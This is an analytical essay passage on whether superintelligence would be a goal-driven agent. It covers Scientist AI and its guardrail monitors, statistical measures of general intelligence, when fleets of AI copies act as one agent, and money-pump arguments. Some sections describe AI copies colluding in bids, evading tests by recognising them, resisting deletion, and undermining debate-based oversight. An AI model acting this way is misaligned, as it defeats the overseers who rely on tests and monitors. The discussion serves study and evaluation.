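### Why companies sell agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools on both cost and intelligence. Tools have to wait for human approval, which is slow. If a system asks for permission 100 times a day and each request takes five minutes to check, the checking takes one person more than eight hours. A company whose system needs no permission can move faster and pay fewer people.

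An agent can also learn faster because it chooses its own data and computations. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,000 temperature settings at which a vaccine spoils. To be certain of the answer, it would need about 670 tests on average if it tried settings at random without repeating any, but only ten if it always tested the middle of the remaining range.

But a system can choose useful data without having any other goal. The 2025 plan for Scientist AI includes a separate generator that proposes experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories. Bengio and colleagues see a danger that a system might tamper with its sources of information, so they would bar it from proposing experiments that involve such tampering. This answers the argument about learning fairly well, but it does less to reduce costs, because people still have to carry out the experiments. An automatic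 guardrail would save them from checking every action, but Bengio says it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A company might then have to pay for a second frontier model. LawZero began with about $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, and hoped to persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to fund training at frontier scale.

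So far the market has gone the way Gwern predicted. In 2025 TIME reported that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees, and as of late 2026 companies sell the leading models as agents. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio himself acknowledges that most leading laboratories, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs, are still betting on autonomous agents. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that laboratories build agents because their users want them.

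This is a serious problem for anyone who predicts that superintelligence will probably be a tool. But the agents that companies sell pursue their customers' goals, and their sales don't show that they have goals of their own. Finding that out requires experiments that measure goals. The market also doesn't show that a superhuman predictor is impossible, since nobody appears to have trained a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models.

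Bengio argues that superintelligence without goals of its own is possible and that people should build it, but he does not expect companies to do so unprompted. He told Fortune that he was now very convinced that AI without hidden goals is possible, and CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers"* reports that he wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. The case for building Scientist AI depends partly on who would control it. A dictator could use an honest oracle to plan a massacre, and one commenter on *Superintelligence 15* thought this was a reason to give AI enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command. Bengio says the technical method also needs strong governance. He and his colleagues accept that people may one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a rogue one, and they would use Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can build it.

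## Whether intelligence is a single ability

Bengio and colleagues treat intelligence as something developers can keep while removing a system's goals. This separation isn't possible under the best-known formal measure of intelligence, which defines intelligence as success at obtaining rewards and expresses it as a single number.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. They settled on how well an agent achieves goals across many different environments, and turned this into a formula:

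Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the intelligence score of the agent *π*, a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment *μ* is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a game, and it sends the agent observations and rewards. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Σ means adding up the results for all environments that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

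In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose only two versions of this game exist. In the first, the coins are fair and *K* is 3, which gives a weight of 1/8. In the second, the coins always match and follow a repeating pattern, and *K* is 6, which gives a weight of 1/64. One agent always guesses one head, so it earns 0.5 in the first game and nothing in the second. Another agent looks for patterns, which wastes some guesses on the fair coins, so it earns 0.4 in the first game and 0.8 in the second.

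- Fixed guesser: 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/64 × 0 = 0.0625
- Pattern-seeker: 1/8 × 0.4 + 1/64 × 0.8 = 0.0625

The agents tie, although only one of them can learn. The pattern-seeker would presumably do better over the infinitely many environments in the full measure. But any set of results can be added up in this way, so a total doesn't show that a single ability produced them. The total also depends on the weights. If another programming language could describe both games in 3 bits, the pattern-seeker would win 0.15 to 0.0625. Nobody can calculate the full score exactly, because *K* is not computable.

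The formula also assumes an agent. Legg and Hutter considered intelligence without any objective, but set it aside because nobody could observe it and it would have no practical consequence. The predictor that helps to design vaccines is a counterexample, since people could observe its intelligence in its answers and use them. It could gain points on the measure only if accuracy were treated as a reward, and would score lower wherever rewards depend on doing something else. Anyone who defines superintelligence as a very high Legg–Hutter score therefore makes it an agent by definition and cannot present its agency as a finding.

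This is a limited kind of agency, however, because the environment determines the rewards. The goal is more like one assigned to the system than one of its own. Genewein and colleagues place at the top of the scale AIXI, a theoretical agent that would achieve the highest possible score but that no computer could run.

### Fodor's three conceptions

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, James Fodor argues that Bostrom's 2014 book switches between three conceptions of intelligence. The first is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do. The second is a single measurable quantity, rather like IQ. The third is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Fodor rates how plausible four steps in Bostrom's argument are on each conception:

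| Step in the argument | Human range of abilities | Single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence grows very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| The system gains every "superpower", such as hacking and social manipulation | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd goal | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It never changes its goal | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

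No conception makes all four steps likely. Fodor admits that the ratings are subjective, and some are open to challenge. He considers rapid growth highly unlikely on the first conception because Bostrom's growth equation needs a single quantity that increases faster as it gets larger, which a collection of separate skills does not provide.

One commenter called this question a red herring, since an AI could improve several abilities at once. A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose an AI's coding improves each month by 10 per cent of its current level in mathematics, and its mathematics improves by 10 per cent of its current level in coding. If both start at 1, both more than triple in a year. The growth could still stop if research needs something that AI cannot speed up. For example, if design and testing each take half of a project's time, making design instantaneous would only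 double the project's speed. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require intelligence to be a single ability, but it could stall at more points if several abilities are involved.

Fodor also finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a system skilled at moral reflection and literature would keep believing that it had reason only to make paperclips. The commenter replied that people with a talent for moral philosophy and a deep grasp of literature have had terrible desires. This is a good argument against the idea that understanding guarantees goodness, but it is weaker support for goals as strange as making paperclips, because even very bad people usually want recognisably human things.

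### General and instrumental intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) make a related objection to a simpler argument that AI threatens human survival. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, usually because of an intelligence explosion, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon accept both premises when each is read charitably, but think "intelligence" has a different sense in each, so the conclusion does not follow.

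Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters, while the orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess program that considers nothing beyond the board threatens nobody. But if it can realise that it needs electricity, they ask why it could not also realise that some things matter more than winning.

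Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad without accepting that it would be, just as a person can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese without believing it. If "bad" means winning fewer games of Go, the system may correctly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad. If "bad" means breaking the Ten Commandments, it may agree that killing is bad and not care. It would also judge any new final goal by its existing one, as the paperclip maximiser does.

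Häggström concedes that this reasoning would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. He also admits that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He credits Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that reflection might lead AI systems towards a set of goals larger than one but much smaller than the orthogonality thesis suggests.

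Häggström's reply convincingly rebuts the idea that being able to reflect on a goal is enough to change it. A historian, for example, can master medieval knights' code of honour without wanting to fight a duel. But the reply leaves open how reflection would affect a system whose goals are mixed or unclear, as people's are.

The first premise may also require less than Müller and Cannon suppose. To dominate people, a system would need broad competence in areas such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and engineering, which are useful for almost any goal. It would not need to write good poetry or have deep ethical insight. Such a system would not be a superintelligence by DeepMind's definition, which covers virtually every domain, but it could still be out of human control. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, though they don't regard this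 as a danger from superintelligence.

### Bodies, cultures and dimensions

The independent writer Dan Bruiger raises a more basic objection in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018). He argues that intelligence began as the capacity of living creatures to survive and breed, and that most of what a brain does is run a body. He says AI researchers select a few skills that modern societies prize, such as formal reasoning, and treat them as the basis of "mind in general", which he considers an incoherent abstraction. In his view, even a robot with cameras and arms would lack a body in the relevant sense, because it would have no long evolutionary history and would not maintain itself as organisms do.

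Limits on communication may also have shaped human thought. Genewein and colleagues discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep internal models and compact abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information. Machines exchange data much faster, so they may never need such abstractions. AI seems to acquire some of them from training on human writing, but it is unclear whether it acquires enough.

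These are good reasons to expect AI to think differently from people, but weaker reasons to doubt that it can outperform them. AlphaFold did not need a body to predict protein shapes, nor did the agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof. Bruiger allows that people could build powerful, broadly capable tools. His argument mainly concerns whether a machine could have values of its own, so it bears more on the claim about agency than on the one about ability.

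Superintelligence does not require a single scale of intelligence either. Häggström treats intelligence as having many dimensions, and says it increases only if it rises on at least one dimension and falls on none. By this rule, a system that scores 80 in biology and 40 in law is neither more nor less intelligent than one that scores 60 and 70. A system that scores 90 in both is more intelligent than either. A superintelligence could therefore be clearly superior to every human even if many other comparisons gave no ranking.

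### What test scores have in common

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Researchers now use similar statistics to test whether abilities rise together in AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of problems) as the tests. They look for the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If that combination accounted for all the variation, one number per model would be enough to reconstruct every score.

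Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a very strong common factor in models' scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found somewhat weaker common factors in much larger groups of models.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor |
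|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66 per cent |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75 per cent |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 per cent, or 77 per cent after removing the trend over time |

The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 per cent. Part of the difference arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that this raises the correlations between tests when the models compared were released years apart. When Krakauer removed each test's average improvement over time, the first factor still explained 77 per cent, so progress over time is only part of the explanation.

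Other analyses are more compatible with separate abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variation, but finds up to three factors distinguishable from random noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first factor explains only about half of the variation. A smaller second factor, of borderline statistical significance, distinguishes models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This factor is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models fit that description so well.

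Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as developers specialise. On a set of four tests, the factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

He also subtracted the common factor and found that the remaining differences were mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. The subtraction itself can produce a figure like this. Subtracting something close to a model's average from its five scores leaves five remainders that add up to nearly zero, and if they vary about equally, their average correlation has to be about −0.25. The positive correlations that remained, between competition mathematics and PhD-level science and between school arithmetic and coding, are more informative.

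Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They predict a model's score from the gap between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = *σ*(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If *α* is 2 and the model's capability is one unit above the difficulty, it should score 88 per cent. On this scale GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

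The predictions are good for most benchmarks with plenty of data. But Ho and colleagues assumed a single number for simplicity, and they say capability is not really one number. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

A scale like this also has no natural units. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models improved steadily, by about 0.55 units a year. When they converted capability into the length of tasks models can complete, the same improvement became a 7.6-fold increase every year. Whether intelligence is rising steadily or exploding therefore depends partly on how one measures it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as from 85 to 100.

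A high overall score can also hide large differences. In Krakauer's data, scores on a coding test had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on a hard test of general knowledge, though the sample was small. Two models could also have the same overall score even if, when they don't know a fact, one guesses half the time and the other one time in twenty. Guessing reflects how a model handles uncertainty as well as how much it knows, but a health agency that needs reliable facts about a vaccine would care about both.

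### Why a common factor need not be a common mechanism

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The Claude factor is slight evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to buy if improving one general ability were enough.

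The statistics cannot show which of these possibilities is true because they are based on differences between models, not on how any model works internally. Richer countries tend to have both better hospitals and better roads, but no single mechanism inside a country produces both. Similarly, a laboratory with more money and computing power can improve a model's coding and biology together, even if different parts of the model handle each. Krakauer draws this distinction between *g* as a statistical regularity and *g* as a cause. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) likewise treats the comparison with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive.

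A common factor can arise even when no general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities and that tests correlate because they share some of them. If there are 100 independent abilities of equal importance and each test uses 60 of them at random, two tests will share 36 on average, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.6.

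To find out whether a model's abilities all depend on one mechanism, researchers would have to change something inside the model. They could train it only on coding and see whether it got better at biology, or disable the parts it uses for coding and see whether it got worse at biology. Even if the model did have a single ability in this sense, its instances would not necessarily share the same goals. For example, two instances negotiating for rival manufacturers would have different goals.

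## When many AI systems count as one agent

Two copies of a model can have exactly the same abilities and still work against each other, so whether they form one agent must depend on something else. A similar question arises for companies, courts and countries. People say that a company wants to enter a market or that a country fears its neighbour, and they often predict events correctly this way. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups really are agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* summarises their 2011 book as saying that a group qualifies if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share beliefs or desires.

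### Consistent members, inconsistent group

A group cannot always form sensible beliefs by counting votes. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows this with three people who vote on P, on Q, and on "P and Q". Suppose the three sit on a vaccine panel, where P is "the vaccine is safe" and Q is "the vaccine works".

| | P: it is safe | Q: it works | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
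| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. Person 2, for example, thinks the vaccine is safe but does not work, and so rejects "P and Q". But the panel has decided that the vaccine is safe, that it works, and that it is not both. If the panel has to license every vaccine that is safe and works, its first two votes require it to license this one, but its third requires it to refuse. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

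A group can even reach a conclusion that no member accepts. In another of their examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise, but a majority of two to one thinks each condition is met. If the group votes on each condition separately and follows the results, it will give up the pay rise although no member thinks it should.

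The dilemma need not be rare. If three panel members decided about P and Q by tossing coins, the panel would contradict itself about 9 per cent of the time, and the figure would approach 25 per cent for very large panels. Copies of one AI model would probably agree with each other much more often than if they tossed coins, so a panel of them would contradict itself less often.

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule of this kind can remove the problem. If a rule accepts every combination of consistent individual views, gives each member equal weight and treats each proposition in the same way, it cannot guarantee that the group's views will be complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements.

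The group could let one member decide everything, which makes it as consistent as that member. It could vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion. Members could talk until their views line up along a single dimension, such as from most to least cautious. If the number of members is odd, the middle member's view then wins every vote. Or the group could require a larger majority. With three propositions, more than two thirds would have to agree, and the vaccine panel would reach no verdict on any of them. Such a group has gaps in its views, rather as an agent made of subagents can have incomplete preferences.

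Groups of AI agents face the same choice. An orchestrator that settles every disagreement has the same role as a member who decides everything. Tomašev and colleagues think the members of a patchwork AGI could form a group agent, much as people form a corporation. The patchwork AGI would need an orchestrator or some other way to keep its conclusions consistent with its premises.

It would also have to stay consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. The first two votes limit what it can sensibly decide in the third. A fleet of agents with no shared record of its decisions could contradict itself without any of the agents noticing.

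However, the theorem is about a group's judgements, not its goals. An encyclopaedia can be consistent without having goals, and people are agents even though they contradict themselves. A test for group agency therefore also has to look at what the group does.

### A test based on prediction

Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond propose such a test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. It resembles Dennett's intentional stance, applied to a group. An observer starts with a detailed model in which each member pursues its own goal, then builds a simpler model in which one decision-maker pursues one goal. The group counts as a single agent if the two models make the same predictions, both when nobody interferes and when someone changes the members' circumstances or preferences.

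The test needs interventions because things can move together without being connected. Two accurate clocks always agree, but if someone stops one, the other keeps going. The test must also rule out empty goals. Any behaviour is consistent with valuing all outcomes equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least some circumstances.

The first example is a common AI design called actor-critic. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor aims to choose the action with the highest prediction, so neither has the goal of getting the most reward. Suppose action A earns a reward 30 per cent of the time and action B 60 per cent. The critic predicts 0.3 and 0.6, and the actor chooses B. If an engineer changes the environment so that B succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the critic lowers its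 prediction for B to 0.2 and the actor switches to A. A single agent with the goal of getting the most reward would have made the same two choices.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for all reward probabilities in a one-step version of the problem. The pair is therefore one agent with a goal that neither part has. Someone who analysed the parts separately could conclude that neither has an incentive to influence the conditions that produce the reward, and would miss that the pair does. The proof assumes that the critic always adjusts fully. A slow critic would keep predicting 0.6 for a while, and the pair would not behave like a single reward-seeker until the critic caught up.

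The second example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from some pollution in their own country, up to a point, and suffers from pollution worldwide:

*U* = *a* × *q* − *b* × *q*² − *d* × *Q*²

Here *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world total. The values of *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. Each country sets its pollution level by some voting system. The researchers reduced *a* for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. They trained this model on 1,000 such changes, tested it on 500 more, and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

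| Voting system | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0 per cent lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6 per cent lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3 per cent higher |

Under VCG voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country then chooses the level with the highest total utility. The good result here was inevitable because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form, so each country is exactly one agent. The small remaining error arises because a neural network had to learn how changes in citizens' preferences affect the country's. The median result is more interesting because the set-up didn't guarantee it. It suggests that a group can behave much like one agent even if its members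 disagree and nobody is in charge.

Under the third system, a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. Each of these dictators has consistent preferences, but the country has no lasting goal of its own. The test is a little unfair to this system because the model predicts a single number for each country and so can't account for the random choice of dictator. But a permanent dictator would make the country fit the model exactly. List and Pettit similarly found that giving one member all the authority makes a group consistent. A fleet of AI agents with a permanent orchestrator might also act as one agent, while a fleet that passed control every hour to an instance with a different assignment would not.

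Sharing a goal is not enough to pass the test. Suppose two copies of a model run two vaccine factories, and each must choose between an old and a new type of vial. Both want to maximise the total benefit, which is 2 if both choose the new type, 1 if both choose the old, and 0 if they differ. If both factories use the old type, one copy switching alone would reduce the benefit from 1 to 0, so both may keep using it. A single agent in charge of both factories would choose the new type. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that two agents with the same utility function may not form a collective agent, but that they do if each correctly expects the other to respond to its choice. They would probably also form one if they could send a message.

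They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its members ever changes its policy in response to changes elsewhere, provided the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decisions depend. This supports Drexler's view that services with fixed behaviour would not merge into one agent. But it is less reassuring about services that developers retrain whenever the results disappoint them, because the services and their developers, taken together, do adapt.

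### Weights, instance, character or deployment

Anyone who applies these ideas to AI must first decide what the members are. In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit compares AI with Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each tree is in one sense an individual, because a forester can cut it down and leave the rest standing, but the grove is also in a sense a single organism that weighs about 6,600 tons.

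The weights are like Pando's shared genes. People who worry that a model might copy itself out of a data centre are usually thinking of the weights. In *Where is the Mind?*, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin report three reasons why Chalmers rejects the model itself as the individual: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently across contexts. The last reason matters most for the prediction test, because someone can probably predict which manufacturer an instance will try to help from its instructions, but not from the weights alone.

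This favours the instance as the unit. Beckmann and Butlin defend a version of this view in which the individual is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. They are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the steps by which a model generates text share too little, beyond the transcript and the weights, to form a lasting individual. They point out that the model also carries internal signals forward from earlier text. When the model Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such signals, each made up of 128 numbers. But the same weights could recalculate all of these signals from the transcript, so it is debatable how much they add to it, and having a rich memory is not the same as having a lasting goal.

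The character a model plays may be a better guide to its goals. Beckmann and Butlin discuss experiments in which researchers trained a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and it began to act like an "evil" character in unrelated conversations. They therefore take seriously two further candidates for the agent: a character within one instance and a character across all instances of a model. Kulveit notes that one set of weights can support both a polite assistant and a sneaky one, and thinks developers could probably recreate a character in a different model by training it on enough examples. If every instance played the same character and this character had lasting goals, thousands of separate conversations could serve those goals.

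The largest unit is the whole deployment, including any orchestrator, tools, shared memory and human staff. In the Navier–Stokes run, some groups of agents tried to prove what others were trying to refute, so up close they would have looked like opponents. But if OpenAI's staff had chosen a different problem, all the groups would presumably have worked on that instead. Treating the entire run as one agent that wanted to settle whichever problem the staff chose would predict this well, although the staff assigned that goal.

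Under the prediction test, an instance and the fleet it belongs to can both be agents, as an employee and a company can. Beckmann and Butlin accept that different questions may call for different answers about what counts as the agent. But the unified-agent view needs one goal for the whole fleet that explains what the instances do across all their conversations and assignments. Kulveit warns that human ideas of individuality can lead people to expect more stable goals from a single model than it has, and to overlook cooperation between systems that look separate.

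### Copies with the same goal

Whether copies are on the same side depends partly on whether their goal refers to the world or to themselves. Suppose two copies both want as little infectious disease in the world as possible, and 100 hours of computing time become available. Neither has any reason to care which of them gets the time, so long as it prevents the most disease. But if each wants as much computing time as possible *for me*, every hour that one receives is an hour the other can't have. Their goals conflict even though their programs are identical, because "me" refers to a different copy in each.

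Bostrom imagined a "functional soup" that an observer might divide into "teleological threads", each defined by its final values. Copies with the same goal about the world would then count as one agent. This definition can be too loose. Two charities that want only to eliminate malaria would be one agent even if they had never heard of each other. They might both send mosquito nets to the same village while another village got none, which a single agent in charge of both budgets would avoid. Bostrom's threads therefore need coordination as well as shared values to pass the prediction test. Defining agents by their final values also works badly for goals that refer to "me", because two copies could have the same goal word for word and still be rivals.

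Training affects which kind of goal copies are likely to have. The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes between sharing weights, internal activity and reward. Developers could give two instances different parts of a maths problem and reward both only if the combined answer is right, which encourages them to help each other. If developers instead rewarded each instance for its own results, training would give neither a direct reason to help the other, despite their identical weights. Developers could also train two different models as one player by having them take turns and share a reward.

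AIs may also need practice to cooperate on a large scale. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo suggests that developers may face a trade-off between making each AI more intelligent and running more copies to teach them to cooperate in larger groups. Developers could also encourage or discourage detailed communication between the copies, so how unified a fleet becomes may depend partly on their choices.

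Copies might sometimes cooperate without communicating. Kulveit invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make the hands fight. A staged fight is easy, but a real one is hard because the same brain controls both hands and knows too much about what each will do. Similarly, a copy that has to criticise another copy's work might reason that the other will decide just as it does, and treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. In the factory example, this reasoning could lead both copies to the new vials without either sending a message.

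However, unlike hands, which share a brain, instances share only weights and cannot see each other's instructions. The reasoning works only if a copy knows that it is dealing with a copy in much the same position. Two instances that bid for rival manufacturers may not know this, and their positions differ anyway. Whether instances act as one agent matters for safety schemes in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such a scheme could fail if the debaters acted as one agent with some aim other than finding the truth.

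Copies that share a goal about the world can still disagree. If one has seen trial results from Brazil and the other from Norway, they may recommend different vaccines. But they have good reason to share their data, since both want the better vaccine to be chosen. Copies working for rival companies would often have reason to hide their data from each other.

### Telling one agent from a partnership

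Cooperation is weak evidence of unity, because separate agents also cooperate when it benefits them. Suppose copies of one model bid for a vaccine contract on behalf of two rival companies. Company A can make a dose for $6 and company B for $8, and the health agency will pay at most $15 a dose. If the copies compete, A should win at a price just under $8, and if B finds a way to make doses for $7, the price should fall to just under $7. If the price stays near $15 whatever B's costs are, the copies are probably colluding, and treating them as one agent that maximises the companies' joint profit would predict their bids well.

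Human cartels do the same thing, though, and they often break down when a member sees a chance to gain by cheating. A tester could let one copy undercut the other without being found out. A copy that cares only about its own company's profit should take the chance, while one that shares a final goal with the other copy should take it only when that serves the goal. A copy that suspects a test might behave differently, so testers would need to vary the temptation and make it hard to recognise as a test.

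The table lists observations that could help distinguish one agent from several. No single row is decisive, but several rows should be stronger evidence if they agree across many different interventions. A fleet that faithfully follows one operator's instructions might also pass most of these tests. It would then be one agent, but with an assigned goal.

| What to observe | Evidence for one agent | Evidence for several agents |
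|---|---|---|
| Someone changes one member's costs or opportunities | The others adjust as a single planner would | The others ignore the change or exploit it |
| Members receive conflicting assignments | They secretly work towards a common outcome | Each pursues its own assignment |
| One member learns something useful to another | It shares the information even if its own assignment suffers | It hides the information when that helps its own side |
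| One member could gain by betraying the rest | It refuses, unless betrayal serves the common goal | It accepts once the gain is large enough |
| The group makes contradictory decisions | Something detects and corrects the contradiction | The contradiction persists |
| An operator deletes one copy | The copy accepts this if others can do its work equally well | The copy protects itself at the others' expense |
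| A different member takes charge | The group keeps its goal | The goal changes with the leader |
| Members cannot communicate | They still choose actions that fit together | They duplicate work or settle for a worse result |

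## Whether high intelligence requires consistent goals

A group that corrects its own contradictions behaves more like one agent than a group that ignores them does. Several influential writers on AI think that any highly capable system would have to correct its contradictions, because inconsistent choices waste resources. If they are right, intelligence alone would push a system towards a single set of goals, whether it began as one program or as thousands. The argument combines a theorem from the 1940s with a story about someone who keeps paying to swap one thing for another and ends up with what they started with.

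### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can describe an agent's choices between gambles. They used four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
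- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided the rest of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when Z is likely enough.

The theorem is that an agent's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

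Suppose a health agency's AI would rather wipe out a disease than halve it, and would rather halve it than change nothing. We can give wiping it out a utility of 1 and changing nothing a utility of 0. Some gamble between these two outcomes will appeal to the AI exactly as much as halving the disease for certain. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of wiping out the disease and a 30 per cent chance of changing nothing, then halving the disease has a utility of 0.7. Offered a gamble in place of halving the disease for certain, the AI should accept one with an 80 per cent chance of success and refuse one with a 60 per cent chance. The utilities represent only these preferences, and doubling them all would describe the same choices.

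The theorem shows what follows if an AI satisfies the axioms, but gives no reason to expect that one will. It doesn't involve competition, waste or survival.

### How a money pump works

The usual argument that high intelligence requires consistent goals is that an agent with inconsistent preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction by Yudkowsky, repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers being in Berkeley to being in San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose.

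Suppose she starts in San Francisco, and each preference is strong enough to justify a $30 taxi ride. She rides to Berkeley, then to San Jose, then back to San Francisco. She has spent $90 to end up where she began, and she has the same reason to set off again. No utility function fits her preferences, because San Francisco would need a higher number than San Jose, San Jose a higher number than Berkeley, and Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco.

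Arbital also describes a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down ten dialysis machines that cost $100,000 each and would save three lives each. The same money could have saved 30 people. If he can't save more lives by spending his budget differently, his choices fit a single price per life, apart from complications with options too large for his budget. This is true even if he has never thought of a price and doesn't care about money at all.

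Omohundro and Yudkowsky argue from cases like these that an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless its choices maximise expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. On this argument, highly capable AI would avoid dominated strategies, so it would act as if it were maximising one utility function. Instrumental convergence would then give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

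Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he thinks a superintelligence may still look consistent to people, because they would be even less able than it is to find its mistakes.

### Shah's objection

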